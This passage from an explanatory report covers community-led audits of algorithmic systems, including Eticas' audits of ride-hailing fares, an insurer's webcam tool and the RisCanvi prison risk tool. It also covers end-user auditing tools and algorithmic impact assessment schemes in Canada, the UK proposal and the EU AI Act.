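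Explainers also need access to the people who built the system. In Kenya, an app that farmers used to diagnose cattle diseases often labelled healthy local breeds as undernourished, apparently because it compared them with larger Western ones. The farmers suspected that it didn't suit their herds, but the local technicians who helped them use it couldn't explain its results. In Nigeria, currency dealers who used an AI forecasting app wanted to cite its developers' reputation to customers, but they had no practical way to find out who had built it.

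An explainer of this kind works for the community but usually meets people one at a time, which would suit someone who is embarrassed to ask a question in front of strangers, as some of the Austrian jobseekers may have been. Explainers could also combine these meetings with group sessions. *Information That Matters* suggests working with civil society organisations, which already help people with money and legal problems. Their staff could explain a decision to one claimant, then bring several claimants together to discuss the system.

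### Do groups make judgement worse?

Discussion can lead people to conform, let a confident speaker dominate or give everyone too much to take in. Naiseh, Webb and colleagues, in *XAI for Group-AI Interaction*, warn about groupthink, in which members value agreement so highly that they stop examining the arguments. They also describe equality bias, which is giving everyone's opinion the same weight even when some people know much more. Their paper draws on earlier research and doesn't test explanations on groups.

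The retired volunteers in *Better Together?* came close to groupthink. Three of the four initially opposed the AMS algorithm. The fourth argued that a flawed system was better than a counsellor who dislikes you. Another member said AI was coming anyway, and one agreed to vote yes only so the group could reach a decision. All four eventually voted yes, both aloud and in private. They had read little about how the algorithm weighed people's characteristics, the information that turned another group against it.

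One of the jobseeker groups had a different problem. It decided against deployment, but three of its five members voted in favour in private ballots afterwards. Anyone who heard only the joint decision would have misjudged what most of the group thought. Private ballots are an easy way to detect this, and the British juries used them too.

A dominant speaker isn't always harmful. The member who changed three votes by pointing out how the algorithm treated women got this from the explanation sheets, where the others could check it. Groups are useful partly because one person may notice what everyone else has missed. But an equally persuasive member who had missed the same facts might have persuaded the group to vote the other way. Schmude and colleagues suggest giving someone the role of devil's advocate, and cite earlier research in which this helped. The groups in that research were using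 an AI's advice to make a decision, which is different from judging whether an institution should use the AI.

Overload also affects people who work alone. One said there was too much information. Another asked for more sheets than almost anyone else and ended up less confident, because so much still seemed to be missing. Dividing the sheets among a group gives each member less to read, but each then sees only part of the information.

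Schmude and colleagues propose plainer language, summaries, clearer navigation, a simple shared task to help strangers get used to working together, and designing explanations with decision subjects. They tested none of these changes. They also didn't compare their 36 sheets with another format, so the study can't show whether separate modules work better than, for example, a short leaflet. The juries had trained facilitators, witnesses on different sides and discussions in groups of three or six, and jurors received £500 for their time. Those conditions probably helped, but there was no jury without them for comparison, and few agencies would pay for five days of discussion about every system.

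People might do better if they study the explanations alone before they meet, since people working alone were better at the details and groups were better at developing arguments. Software could help with the first stage. *Improving Group Deliberation through AI-Guided Self-Reflection* (2026) describes a chatbot that asks people how something would work in practice, step by step, so that they notice what they know and what they are only assuming. To find out whether this order helps the people a system scores, researchers could randomly assign jobseekers to study alone, in a group, or alone and then in a group, with the same total time. They would need to test each person separately, because a group can give the right answer even if only one member understands it.

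## How do communities audit AI systems, and what have they found?

The jobseekers and jurors worked with explanations prepared for them. When an institution explains little or nothing, the people it affects can try to test its system themselves. Auditors call this an adversarial audit if the operator doesn't cooperate. Adversarial auditors usually can't inspect the model or its training data, so they must infer how it treats people from its outputs.

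Eticas, an auditing organisation founded by Gemma Galdon-Clavell, has carried out several of these audits with charities, worker groups and campaigners. Eticas' *Latest News* describes a 2026 guide with seven use cases from four countries, though a companion piece reports only five completed audits. Eticas found fewer than twenty independent audits of deployed AI systems published over a decade across Africa, Latin America, the Caribbean, South Asia and Southeast Asia.

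### How does an outside audit work?

Galdon-Clavell, Wu and Byrum, in *Community-led AI Audits*, divide the work into nine steps. The auditor and the community:

1. choose a system
2. learn about its context and possible harms
3. identify everyone involved
4. check what data they can legally obtain
5. build alliances
6. design the methods
7. collect data
8. analyse the data
9. recommend changes

Suppose a claimants' organisation suspects that the benefits agency treats group A unfairly. Its members might start by comparing their experiences and notice that most of the members the agency flagged do seasonal work. They can't tell from these stories how often the agency flags seasonal workers, but they can now ask a question that an outsider might not have thought of. Members may also know which forms tend to cause trouble, or when the agency last changed its procedures.

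A single bad outcome can also suggest what to test, but it can't show that a system is faulty. Desmarais (2024), in *Algorithm used in Catalan prisons has ‘substantial deficiencies,’ audit finds*, mentions a Spanish woman whose husband killed her after VioGén, a police tool, had rated her risk as low. If a tool correctly estimates that 10,000 women each have a 1 in 1,000 risk of being attacked, about ten will still be attacked. An auditor would need to know whether women with low ratings are attacked more often than the ratings imply.

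Once the auditor has identified everyone involved, including decision subjects who never use the system, there are seven methods to choose from, which can establish different things:

| Method | What people do | What it can establish | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experimental users | Real people use the system as the auditor instructs | How results differ under chosen conditions | Usually a small sample |
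| Crowdsourcing | People donate records of their ordinary use | What the system did to those people | Volunteers may be unusual |
| Ethnography | Researchers interview and observe people | How people use the system and experience its decisions | Can't give reliable rates |
| Comparing outputs | The auditor compares predictions with what happened, or with another system | How often the system is wrong, and for whom | Needs data on outcomes |
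| Sock puppets | The auditor creates test accounts with chosen traits | Whether changing one trait changes the result | Works only for traits an account can display |
| Scraping | Someone sends repeated queries and saves the results | How results vary by time or place | Doesn't show why they vary |
| Code review | The auditor reads the code and training data | How the system calculates its results | Requires access that operators rarely give |

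Galdon-Clavell and colleagues list the methods roughly in this order, from most to least community participation. Communities have a mainly advisory role in sock puppet audits and scraping, though these methods can produce far more data than interviews. A community can still shape a sock puppet audit by deciding which traits the test accounts should have.

Test accounts are most informative in pairs. If two accounts differ only in postcode and consistently get different prices, the cause must be the postcode or something the system infers from it. This method suits services that anyone can query, but the claimants' organisation couldn't lawfully invent benefit claims. The method could also miss the agency's rule about irregular incomes, because that rule applies equally to members of both groups.

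The last step is to report the findings in a form people can use. Galdon-Clavell and colleagues advise planning for this from the start, so that a community considering a lawsuit collects evidence relevant to the case. Amnesty International's *Algorithmic Accountability Toolkit* (2025) likewise treats an investigation as part of an effort to end abusive systems. Planning for how the findings will be used makes them more useful, but an auditor who already wants to sue may be less inclined to look for innocent explanations.

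Publishing the code and data lets others check for such mistakes, though it can expose the people who took part. Galdon-Clavell and colleagues recommend replacing dates of birth with ages, and postcodes with the names of local authorities. This protects participants but would prevent anyone from checking a claim about differences between postcodes.

### Who sends in their data?

Under Article 15 of the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), people can ask an organisation for a copy of the personal data it holds about them. If many members of a community make these requests, they can pool the results without the organisation's help.

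Helping with an audit takes time, and participants may gain nothing from it. In June 2022, Eticas' *Adversarial audit of ride-hailing platforms* (2023) asked Uber passengers in Madrid to request their trip records, wait a few days for them and pass them on anonymously. It aimed to find out whether trips cost more in poorer neighbourhoods, but too few records arrived to analyse.

Even a large response can mislead, because people with a grievance are more likely to volunteer. Suppose 10% of the benefits agency's flagged claimants send in their data, but only 2% of the others do:

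| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged volunteers | 40 | 40 |
| Other volunteers | 32 | 152 |
| Share of volunteers flagged | 56% | 21% |
| Share of all claimants flagged | 20% | 5% |

The volunteers' data make the agency appear to flag far more people than it does. They also make the ratio between the two groups' rates look like about 2.7 (56% to 21%), when it is actually four.

The organisation could avoid this distortion by comparing odds, meaning the number of flagged people divided by the number of unflagged people. Among the volunteers, the odds are 40/32 in group A and 40/152 in group B, so group A's are 4.75 times as high. Among all claimants, the odds are 400/1,600 and 400/7,600, which gives the same ratio because being flagged made people in both groups five times as likely to volunteer.

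If the organisation had better contacts among flagged members of group A, and 20% of them volunteered, the ratio would double to 9.5. Nobody could detect this from the donated data alone. The organisation would need to recruit people at random, or at least find out how many people it had asked in each group and how many had replied.

### Do ride-hailing apps charge poor neighbourhoods more?

Eticas carried out the ride-hailing audit with the Taxi Project 2.0, which represents the interests of taxi workers, and Observatorio TAS, which defends platform workers. They examined Uber, Cabify and Bolt, whose fares rise and fall with supply and demand.

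To compare the companies' prices, the auditors used software to request fares on eight routes in Madrid and seven in Andalusia every ten minutes for three months. The software made roughly 13,000 requests per route, far more than volunteers could have made by hand. The auditors then calculated correlations, which are 1 when two prices move perfectly in step and 0 when they have no linear relationship. Uber's and Cabify's fares had correlations of 0.40 to 0.46 on every Andalusian route. Uber's and Bolt's had correlations of 0.56 to 0.66 on five of the Madrid routes, but almost no correlation on most of the Andalusian ones.

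Eticas concluded that the algorithms were colluding on some of the most important routes, but the data don't establish this. If it rains and more people want a ride, each company may independently add €3, and their fares will rise together. To look for coordination, an auditor could compare fares at times when demand was similar, or check whether one company regularly changes its fares just after another does. Spain's competition authority had already considered complaints about Uber and Cabify and decided in 2020 that the two companies set their prices independently, although one board member objected that the case had received too little attention.

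Independent checking is more important here because the partners, taxi drivers, compete with these platforms and could benefit from a finding of collusion. That doesn't make the price data wrong, but a passenger who likes cheap fares might have chosen a different question. Digital Freedom Fund's *Collusion and discriminatory practices by urban transportation platforms* reports that the Taxi Project was preparing a submission to the competition authority.

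After the appeal for passengers' records failed, the auditors compared fares on 20 short routes in Madrid and Málaga. Eight were in low-income neighbourhoods, four in middle-income ones and eight in high-income ones, and each neighbourhood had one route of about 2 km and one of about 4 km. Trips tended to cost more per kilometre where incomes were lower. The correlation between income and price per kilometre was −0.11 for Uber, −0.37 for Cabify and −0.27 for Bolt.

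None of the three results is statistically significant, although Eticas said they all were. With 20 trips, a correlation must be about 0.44 or stronger, in either direction, to pass the usual test. If income and price were unrelated, correlations at least as strong as the ones observed would arise by chance about 64% of the time for Uber, 11% for Cabify and 25% for Bolt. Eticas reported 0.9%, 0.1% and 0.2%.

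The individual fares show how fragile the pattern is. These are the average fares, with and without one low-income neighbourhood in the north of Málaga:

| | High-income areas | Low-income areas | Low-income areas without northern Málaga |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uber | €6.18 | €6.29 | €5.98 |
| Cabify | €5.45 | €7.32 | €5.59 |
| Bolt | €5.66 | €7.60 | €5.72 |

In that neighbourhood, Cabify charged €12.48 for both trips and Bolt charged €18.60 for one of them. Those three fares account for almost all of the difference for these two companies. They may reflect a shortage of cars that day or a lasting problem in the area, and repeated requests would have shown which. The audit's conclusion nevertheless singles out Uber, for which the evidence was weakest. According to the companies' terms, fares depend on the supply of cars, demand and the length of the trip.

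### What could drivers explain?

The same audit included interviews with Uber and Cabify drivers and a manager at a company that owns a fleet of cars. The interviews revealed more about how the system works than the price data did. In Spain, most drivers work for a fleet company, so both an app and an employer make decisions about them. The app matches drivers with passengers, scores the drivers and can lock them out. The fleet company assigns shifts and decides most punishments.

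The manager said that drivers who miss an earnings target may get a worse car or a less profitable area, which makes the next target harder to meet. One driver said that Cabify allows at most two cancellations in 24 hours, and screenshots showed that its app doesn't ask for the reason. The software may therefore be unable to distinguish a driver who cancels because of an emergency from one who doesn't want the trip.

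Other screenshots showed that Cabify gave different internal rankings to drivers who had worked similar hours and earned similar amounts. The ranking must depend on something else, but the auditors couldn't establish what. They suspected that absences from work count against drivers, which would be serious if those absences included sick leave. Testing this would require the rankings of many drivers before and after an absence. Eticas acknowledges that it is still unclear whether lawful absences affect a driver's ability to work.

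The interviews show how a penalty can arise, but not how often. Drivers also knew things that scraped fares could not have shown. One was still waiting for tips from Uber, and another had yet to receive any from Cabify. Cabify's software showed managers the tip for each ride, but workers' payslips combined wages, bonuses and tips in one figure, so drivers couldn't check whether they had received their tips.

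### Did an insurer's camera misjudge people with Down syndrome?

Eticas' *Invisible No More* (2023) tested Azul, a tool from the insurer Zurich that uses a webcam to estimate a person's age, body mass index (BMI) and whether they smoke, then offers an indicative price for life insurance. Cedown Jerez, an organisation for people with Down syndrome, helped recruit 20 participants, 12 men and eight women. The comparison group had nine men and 11 women without Down syndrome. Everyone in both groups was between 19 and 32.

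Azul's age estimates were wrong by an average of 7.19 years for people with Down syndrome and 4.45 years for people without it. (The audit also mistakenly gives these figures as percentages.) Azul tended to overestimate the ages of people with Down syndrome, while its errors for the other group were fairly balanced between overestimates and underestimates.

The most striking errors went the other way. Azul estimated that a 23-year-old woman with Down syndrome was 5 and that a 24-year-old was 8. Eticas reports that the tool generally made women with Down syndrome look younger and men look older. With only eight women, two errors this large could greatly affect any average. They show that the tool can fail badly, but not how often it would.

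Some of the published numbers are also inconsistent. The audit reports errors from −14 to +21 years for people with Down syndrome. If a negative number means that Azul guessed too young, the 23-year-old's error should be −18, which is outside that range. An error of +21 would also be impossible, because nobody was younger than 19 and Azul's highest estimate for this group was 39, so the error could be at most +20.

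The BMI results have similar problems. The average error was 3.82 units for people with Down syndrome and 2.98 for the others, but the first group included people with much higher BMIs, up to 37.9 compared with 27.6. The tool might be less accurate for heavier people in general. To find out, the auditors could have compared people with and without Down syndrome who had similar BMIs. They also say an estimate of 30.4 was too high for a man whose BMI was 37.9, when it was too low. They couldn't test the smoking estimates with this sample, since only one participant with Down syndrome smoked, compared with eight in the other group.

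An inaccurate estimate doesn't necessarily lead to an unfair price. Eticas infers that people with Down syndrome could pay more, because insurers charge more for older and heavier people, but its audit reports errors in the estimates and doesn't compare the prices offered. Azul also asks people to confirm its estimates before it shows the price, so someone who noticed a mistake might be able to correct it. This check may work less well for people who find the screens hard to follow. Eticas also criticises Azul for treating a click on a button labelled "More Information" as consent.

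Eticas also argues that underestimating women's ages could let minors buy insurance. But underestimating an adult's age would not by itself let a child buy it. The larger concern would be that the tool doesn't stop someone whose age it estimates as five.

A second test used DeepFace, a freely available program that analyses photographs of faces. It correctly identified 43% of women with Down syndrome as women, compared with 80% of women without it. The comparison photographs showed famous people, and developers had trained the underlying models largely on pictures of celebrities, which may partly explain why the program did better on that group.

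The audit reports that the program identified gender correctly for 72% of people with Down syndrome and 97.4% of the others. The 97.4% is hard to reconcile with the 80% accuracy for women, because both figures can be right only if women made up no more than about 13% of the photographs of people without Down syndrome. Elsewhere, the audit reports almost the same number for the model's general accuracy, so the auditors may have used that number here by mistake.

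Down syndrome can involve distinctive facial features, so software trained on few such faces would plausibly make more mistakes on them. The audit found evidence of those mistakes but didn't test their cause. One test would be to add photographs of people with Down syndrome to the training data and measure whether the errors became less frequent.

How far the community led this audit is also debatable. People with Down syndrome took part in the tests, and an organisation they trusted recruited them. Before the tests, the auditors interviewed four experts, including a prosecutor responsible for protecting people with disabilities and an engineer who was also a social psychologist. Galdon-Clavell and colleagues describe participants as donating their data. The participants' involvement makes this a participatory audit, but they would have had more control if they had chosen the question or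 judged the results.

### What did two audits find in Catalan prisons?

Catalan prisons have used a tool called RisCanvi since 2009 to estimate the risk that a prisoner will reoffend. It combines 43 factors, such as education and history of violence, and rates the risk as low, medium or high. The result goes into the report that a judge reads when a prisoner applies for parole. AlgorithmWatch's *In Catalonia, the RisCanvi algorithm helps decide whether inmates are paroled* quotes a justice department official confirming that no outsider had audited RisCanvi in eleven years.

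Eticas later worked with Irídia, an organisation that defends prisoners' rights, to audit a tool that affects prisoners. Irídia identified people to interview, gained their trust and helped conduct the interviews. The auditors also used public data on 3,600 prisoners released in 2015. The figure of 7,713 often cited for this audit is the number of people the tool affected in 2022, not the number whose records Eticas studied.

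Eticas' *Automating (In)Justice* concludes that RisCanvi does not meet the required standards of reliability or fairness. Prisoners knew little about the tool, and staff often didn't understand how it reached its ratings. Staff changed fewer than 5% of its results.

That percentage may be low because staff agree with the tool or because they don't feel able to challenge it. In the interviews, prison workers said they didn't feel capable of contradicting its ratings, which supports the second explanation. But Galdon-Clavell told Desmarais that no inside data showed how people handled the tool's suggestions. An auditor could collect such data by asking staff to judge cases before seeing the rating. If staff disagreed with the tool in 30 of 100 cases but changed only five ratings, they would be deferring to it.

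Antonio Andrés Pueyo, the psychologist who began developing RisCanvi for the Catalan government in 2009, replied that it reduces mistakes when prisoners are released and helps professionals work together. He also said the tool had changed substantially since 2015. From 2016, it distinguished between types of risk, such as violence against other prisoners and violence against oneself, which he believes reduced false alarms. The justice department did not respond to Desmarais before publication.

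His objection limits what the 2015 data can show about the current tool. It doesn't affect the interviews in the same way, because prisoners can still be unaware of a system after its developers improve it.

Andrés Pueyo also pointed out that officials can adjust the tool to release more or fewer people. If they lower the score that counts as high risk, the tool will miss fewer people who go on to reoffend, but it will wrongly label more people as high risk who would not have reoffended. An accuracy audit can't determine which mistake is worse, and prisoners and victims of crime might well disagree.

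Dribia, a Spanish firm, conducted another audit using the justice department's own data from 2015 to 2020, which Eticas lacked. It found no "serious discriminatory biases" by age, gender or nationality. The department published *Auditoria de l'algorisme RisCanvi* (2024), which appears to be this audit, several months before Eticas published its own.

Dribia's evidence on differences between groups is probably stronger, because it covered more years and came from the department's records. Despite its general conclusion, Dribia also found that RisCanvi failed to identify the risk of reoffending among prisoners under 30 who had been violent in prison, and that it underestimated the risk of self-harm among women and young people. A woman who needed protection from self-harm might suffer from that error even if the tool's reoffending ratings were equally accurate for women and men.

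The two audits complement each other. Dribia could compare thousands of ratings with what happened later. Eticas could learn that many of the prisoners didn't know the tool existed, so they couldn't contest their ratings, whether or not the ratings were accurate.

### Do ride-hailing apps serve Roma neighbourhoods less well?

Eticas has also studied whether ride-hailing apps serve Roma neighbourhoods in Spain less well than others. Many Roma people live in informal settlements that don't appear in official records, partly because residents distrust government surveys. Fundación Secretariado Gitano, an organisation that has worked with Roma communities for years, supplied the locations the auditors needed to make the comparison. Galdon-Clavell and colleagues give this as an example of knowledge that only a community or its allies have. They described the audit in January 2025, when it was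 unfinished, and gave no results.

A high rate of failed requests in Roma neighbourhoods would mean little without a comparison to similar neighbourhoods. Suppose a service is unavailable 25% of the time in Roma neighbourhoods, 10% across the city, and 22% in other neighbourhoods with similar incomes and distances from the centre. Most of the 15-point gap between Roma neighbourhoods and the city would be related to distance and income. The remaining three points might come from something specific to Roma neighbourhoods, or from chance if the auditors made few requests.

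Such a gap would still harm residents if distance caused it, because they couldn't get a car, but the remedy might be different. Paying drivers more for trips to the edge of the city might help in that case, but it would do little if drivers were refusing to go to places they associate with Roma people.

Drivers can discriminate without an algorithm. For *Disabled and Romani passengers face similar levels of discrimination*, Simonovits, Kurdi and Simonovits (2023) sent 1,005 ride requests to drivers on a Hungarian carpooling platform, where each driver decides whom to accept. They found that Roma and disabled passengers faced similar levels of discrimination but different levels of open hostility.

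The causes are harder to separate in a ride-hailing app. A message that no cars are available might mean that few drivers were nearby, that the app didn't offer them the trip, or that they all declined it. The company's records of which drivers received an offer, and how they responded, could show which of these happened. Without those records, the auditors could ask drivers to keep their own, which would add the drivers' view of the system to the passengers'.

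An outside audit alone can sometimes identify a cause. If thousands of paired ride requests differed only in the passenger's name and received different fares, the name would be the cause. Pick-up points are harder to pair because two neighbourhoods always differ in more than one way. An auditor can choose places that match in distance, income and traffic, but can't rule out every other difference.

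### Can people without technical training audit a system?

In all of these audits, specialists did most of the analysis. Some researchers have instead built tools that let ordinary users test a system. Galdon-Clavell and colleagues object that such tools may exclude people with poor access to technology and can shift the burden onto individuals, who may lack the technical knowledge to investigate and build a case.

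IndieLabel, which Lam, Gordon and colleagues presented in *End-User Audits* (2022), was designed to reduce the work an audit requires of users. It helps them test software that scores online comments for toxicity. A user would normally have to rate thousands of comments to find where they disagree with the software. With IndieLabel, they rate a small number, and the tool predicts their ratings of the rest by comparing their answers with those of earlier raters, somewhat as a film service bases recommendations on the tastes of similar viewers. The user then looks for topics on which the software's scores differ most from their predicted ratings, checks the examples and writes a report.

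Seventeen people without technical training audited a popular toxicity-detection model. They found problems that experts had already documented, along with others that had received little attention. The model missed veiled forms of hate that reinforce stigma, and it wrongly flagged slurs that marginalised communities had reclaimed. People who regularly hear a reclaimed slur used affectionately may immediately notice an error that an expert might never think to test for.

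These findings show that the model's output differed from particular users' judgments, which does not always mean the model was wrong. Two members of a community may disagree about whether outsiders should see a reclaimed slur, or whether anyone should use it. The predictions might also be less accurate for people whose views differ from those of most earlier raters, and these people may be the most likely to notice something new. Users can guard against this by reading the comments themselves before they report a problem.

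More recent work extends the idea to systems that make predictions about people. *Empowering Stakeholders with Participatory Auditing of Predictive AI* (2026) covers end-users and decision subjects, with health as one of its topics. The University of Glasgow's *Research project launches free tool to make AI safer and more trustworthy* (2026) announced a free tool to help organisations, policymakers and the public identify the benefits and harms of AI applications. Tools like this can reduce the skill an audit requires, but they can't reveal results that an operator keeps secret.

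People may also want more than a chance to find faults. In a bias bounty, a company rewards people who find bias in its systems. *Bound by the Bounty* (2023) describes a workshop where members of the organisation Queer in AI and their colleagues asked queer participants to criticise and redesign this idea. Participants questioned who would own a bounty, whether its incentives were right and whether it would work. The researchers concluded that communities should own bounties and combine them with other forms of participation, such as designing systems together.

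Who runs an audit affects what it can find. A company that runs a bounty can choose which system people test and which reports earn a reward. If it pays only for reports of biased outputs, someone who thinks the system shouldn't exist can't earn a reward for saying so. Paying people for their reports helps address unpaid labour, but it doesn't give them control over which questions the audit covers.

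Affected people can also help define what counts as a fault. In *EARN Fairness* (2024), Luo, Nakao and colleagues asked 18 people without knowledge of AI to consider a credit rating system. Each person learned about several measures of fairness, chose among them and said how much unfairness they would accept. Participants then met in teams to negotiate a shared choice, and the researchers report that the process helped the teams agree.

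Whether a system passes an audit can depend on which measure of fairness is used. For example, a benefits agency could flag the same share of people in group A and group B for fraud, or it could ensure that flagged people in both groups are equally likely to have committed it. If the groups' true fraud rates differ, the agency often can't do both. Experts can explain this conflict, but they have no special authority to decide which measure matters more.

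Members of a team may still disagree after it reaches a joint decision. A claimant who has been wrongly investigated, for example, might give way to people who haven't. An auditor should therefore report members' private votes as well as the joint decision. In the Austrian focus groups, the private votes contradicted one joint decision.

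## What do algorithmic impact assessments tell the people affected?

Outside auditors can spend months working out what the operator already knows or could easily find out. An algorithmic impact assessment makes the operator do this work, usually before it starts using the system. How much that helps the people affected depends on what the operator has to write down and who gets to read it.

### From highways to algorithms

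The idea of an impact assessment comes from environmental law. Since 1970, the US National Environmental Policy Act has required federal agencies to write a detailed statement before any major action that would significantly affect the environment, such as building a highway. The statement describes the expected damage and the alternatives to the plan. Agencies have usually published a draft, invited comments and replied to them in the final version, so residents could learn about a planned highway while there was still time to object.

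The US National Environmental Policy Act doesn't require an agency to choose the least harmful option. The Supreme Court held in 1989 that the law prohibits uninformed decisions but not unwise ones, so an agency can accurately describe the damage a highway will do and then build it.

In 2018 the AI Now Institute in New York proposed a similar procedure for public agencies that use algorithms. In *Algorithmic Impact Assessments*, Reisman, Schultz and colleagues asked agencies to tell the public about a system before buying it, assess its likely effects, let outside researchers study it and invite comments. People would also be able to challenge an assessment they considered inadequate. Early notice matters because an agency that has already paid for a system and trained its staff may be reluctant to give it up.

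Katyal's *Private Accountability in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* extends impact assessments to private companies. She argues that legislators have been reluctant to act, so companies should adopt impact statements, codes of conduct and protection for whistleblowers. One of her examples is a legal complaint that Facebook let employers show job advertisements only to men. Women who never saw the advertisements could hardly object to being excluded. They could have learned of it from an impact statement, but only if the company had looked for the problem and published what it found.

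### What an assessment contains

A full assessment covers the system's purpose, the groups it affects, the expected harms, the alternatives and the safeguards, and someone then publishes it. For the benefits agency that flags 800 of its 10,000 claimants, it might look like this:

| Part | What the agency might write | What claimants might ask |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Choose 800 claims to check for fraud | How will the agency judge whether the model works? |
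| Affected groups | All claimants, including seasonal workers | Which groups did the agency compare? |
| Expected harms | Some honest claimants will face checks and late payments | How many, and in which groups? |
| Alternatives | Choose claims at random | How much fraud would each method find? |
| Safeguards | Staff review every flagged claim | How long does a review take? |
| Publication | A summary on the agency's website | What does the summary leave out? |

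The section on alternatives can show how using a model changes who gets checked. If the agency chose 800 claims at random, it would check about 160 people in group A and 640 in group B. The model flags 400 in each group, about 240 more people in group A than random selection would. The agency might reply that the model finds more fraud, and claimants could then ask for the figures. If the assessment included no alternative, the agency might never have to make that argument.

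Before launch, the agency can only estimate these numbers, for example by running the model on last year's claims. The estimates may be wrong, so a useful assessment needs updating once real results come in.

### Canada's directive

Canada launched a mandatory assessment scheme for federal departments in March 2019, according to the Government of Canada's *Progress on AI in government*. The 2023 version of the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making* requires the senior official in charge of a programme to complete an assessment and publish the results before the system goes live. The government amended the directive again in 2025.

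The assessment assigns the system to one of four levels. Level I decisions have little or no impact, and their effects are often brief and reversible. Level IV decisions have very high impacts that are often irreversible. The level determines what else the department has to do. At level I it needs no outside review. At level II it must consult at least one expert, and at level IV at least two. It must also publish either the full review or a plain-language summary. At levels III and IV, a person must make the final decision in each case.

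The level also determines who has to approve the system. Levels I and II need no special approval, level III needs approval from the department's most senior official, and level IV needs approval from the Treasury Board, a committee of ministers. An assessment can therefore lead that official or the Board to block a high-impact system, but both are part of the government that wants to use it.

Departments don't have to consult the people affected. The experts can come from universities, other public bodies, contractors or non-governmental organisations, so a department could choose either a contractor or a researcher who works closely with claimants. Departments must set up tests for unintended bias before launch, but the 2023 text doesn't specifically require them to publish how often the system flags or refuses each group.

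In a review of the directive, the Government of Canada reported that stakeholders wanted a public register of automated systems, more public deliberation, and assessments that were better and easier to find. A published assessment does little for the people affected if they don't know where to find it. The directive also doesn't cover private companies. Chambers' *Doing Business In* (2026) reports that Canada's proposed general AI law lapsed when parliament dissolved before the 2025 election.

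### A design that gives patients a say

In 2022 the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research organisation, published a design for an algorithmic impact assessment in which affected people take part. It was for a planned NHS collection of medical images that developers could apply to use. A developer would first write down what its project might do to patients and others. Patients and members of the public would then discuss the project in a workshop, and the developer would revise the assessment in response. A committee would read the revised assessment before deciding whether to grant access to the images, and the assessment would become public.

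This gives the assessment force, because a developer that did it badly might not get the data. It also lets people raise problems before a product exists. For instance, a patient might ask whether a tool for reading scans would work for people who can't lie flat. But the committee controls only the images. A developer it turned away could train the same product on another hospital's scans, and a hospital that later bought the product might use it in ways nobody at the workshop had considered.

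### What Article 27 requires

The EU's AI Act calls its version a fundamental rights impact assessment. It applies to many "high-risk" systems, a legal category that includes AI used in areas such as hiring, credit and public benefits. The European Commission's *Article 27* sets out who must write one: public bodies, private companies that provide public services, and organisations that use AI to assess people's creditworthiness or to price life and health insurance. They must do it before they first use the system, and it has to describe:

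- how they will use the system
- how long and how often they will use it
- the categories of people and groups it is likely to affect
- the specific risks of harm to those people and groups
- how humans will oversee it
- what they will do if the harm occurs, including how people can complain

Article 27 requires the organisation to think about groups, but not to give a rate for each group or discuss alternatives. If the benefits agency were in the EU and its model counted as high-risk, it could truthfully write that the model affects seasonal workers, that honest claimants may face delays and that staff review every flag. Claimants who read this still wouldn't learn how often the agency flags each group.

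The agency wouldn't have to ask claimants what to include. The European Commission's *Recital 96* suggests that organisations "could involve" representatives of affected groups, independent experts and civil society organisations where appropriate, but recitals explain the purpose of an EU law and don't create duties of their own.

Article 27 requires the organisation to send its results to a market surveillance authority, the regulator that enforces the Act, but not to publish them. Some of the findings become public through an EU database, where Article 49 requires public authorities to register their use of most high-risk systems. Annex VIII requires the entry to include a summary of the assessment's findings.

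Some people therefore get no summary of the assessment. A private bank that scores loan applicants must do an assessment and notify the regulator, but Article 49 doesn't require it to register a summary. Police, migration and border authorities register in a non-public section of the database, and their entries don't include the summary. A person refused entry at a border has no more right to see the findings than a loan applicant, though they may have much more at stake.

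The organisation has to notify the regulator but doesn't have to wait for approval. A regulator that thinks the assessment is poor has to use its other powers, perhaps after the system has started making decisions.

The four schemes compare as follows:

| Scheme | Who writes the assessment? | Must they consult affected people? | What can the public see? | Can it stop a deployment? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
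| AI Now's proposal | The agency | Yes, through public comments | The system's existence, the assessment and plans for outside review | Not by itself, but people could challenge an inadequate assessment |
| Canada (2023 text) | The department | No | The results, plus an expert review or summary from level II | Yes, at levels III and IV, if officials or ministers withhold approval |
| Ada Lovelace Institute's design | The developer | Yes, in a workshop | The assessment | It can lead the committee to refuse access to the images |
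| EU Article 27 | The organisation using the system | No | A summary, from most public authorities | No, the organisation needs no approval |

The two schemes that require consultation are proposals. Canada and the EU, which have written assessments into binding rules, leave it optional.

### What changed in 2026?

The EU amended the AI Act before these duties took effect. The European Parliament approved the changes by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions (European Parliament, *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence*). The amending law was published on 24 July and entered into force three days later (Cuatrecasas, *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, 2026).

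The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) kept the Article 27 assessments but postponed the duties for most stand-alone high-risk systems from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. Organisations already have to write a data protection impact assessment when their use of personal data is likely to put people at high risk. If that assessment meets part of Article 27, the Omnibus also lets them refer to it or copy the relevant passages.

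The argument for the changes is mainly practical. Technical standards were late, and many countries had not set up the authorities to enforce the rules, so compliance was harder than lawmakers had expected. Letting organisations reuse their work also seems sensible, because making the benefits agency describe its claimants and the risks to them a second time wouldn't protect anyone.

The main objection is that organisations will use the shortcut to avoid the work. In *The AI Omnibus* (2026), the digital rights network EDRi and eight other organisations accept that cross-references are not necessarily a problem. But they warn that data protection assessments tend in practice to focus on data security, and that automation can harm people in ways that have nothing to do with personal data. The agency could store everyone's income records securely and still check group A four times as often.

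The amended text allows a cross-reference only where the other document already meets the obligation, so an agency that skipped the analysis of affected groups would be breaking the law. This might go unnoticed, though, because nobody has to approve the assessment. Much may depend on the questionnaire that the EU's AI Office has to design. If it has separate questions about each affected group, an agency will find it harder to answer by citing its security policy.

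EDRi also argues that the delay encourages companies to release systems before the deadline. Systems already on the market by then are mostly exempt from the new duties unless their design changes significantly. Public authorities, however, have until 2 August 2030 to bring existing systems into line. A claimant whose benefits agency launched a model in 2026 might therefore wait four years for the law to require an assessment.

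One of the amendments could make assessments more informative. It allows organisations that use high-risk systems to process sensitive data, such as ethnicity or health, when this is strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. An agency that could never calculate its flag rates by ethnicity might now be able to, subject to strict safeguards. The law doesn't require it to do so, and EDRi worries that the exception will make the use of sensitive data routine.

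### What could residents of one Dutch city learn?

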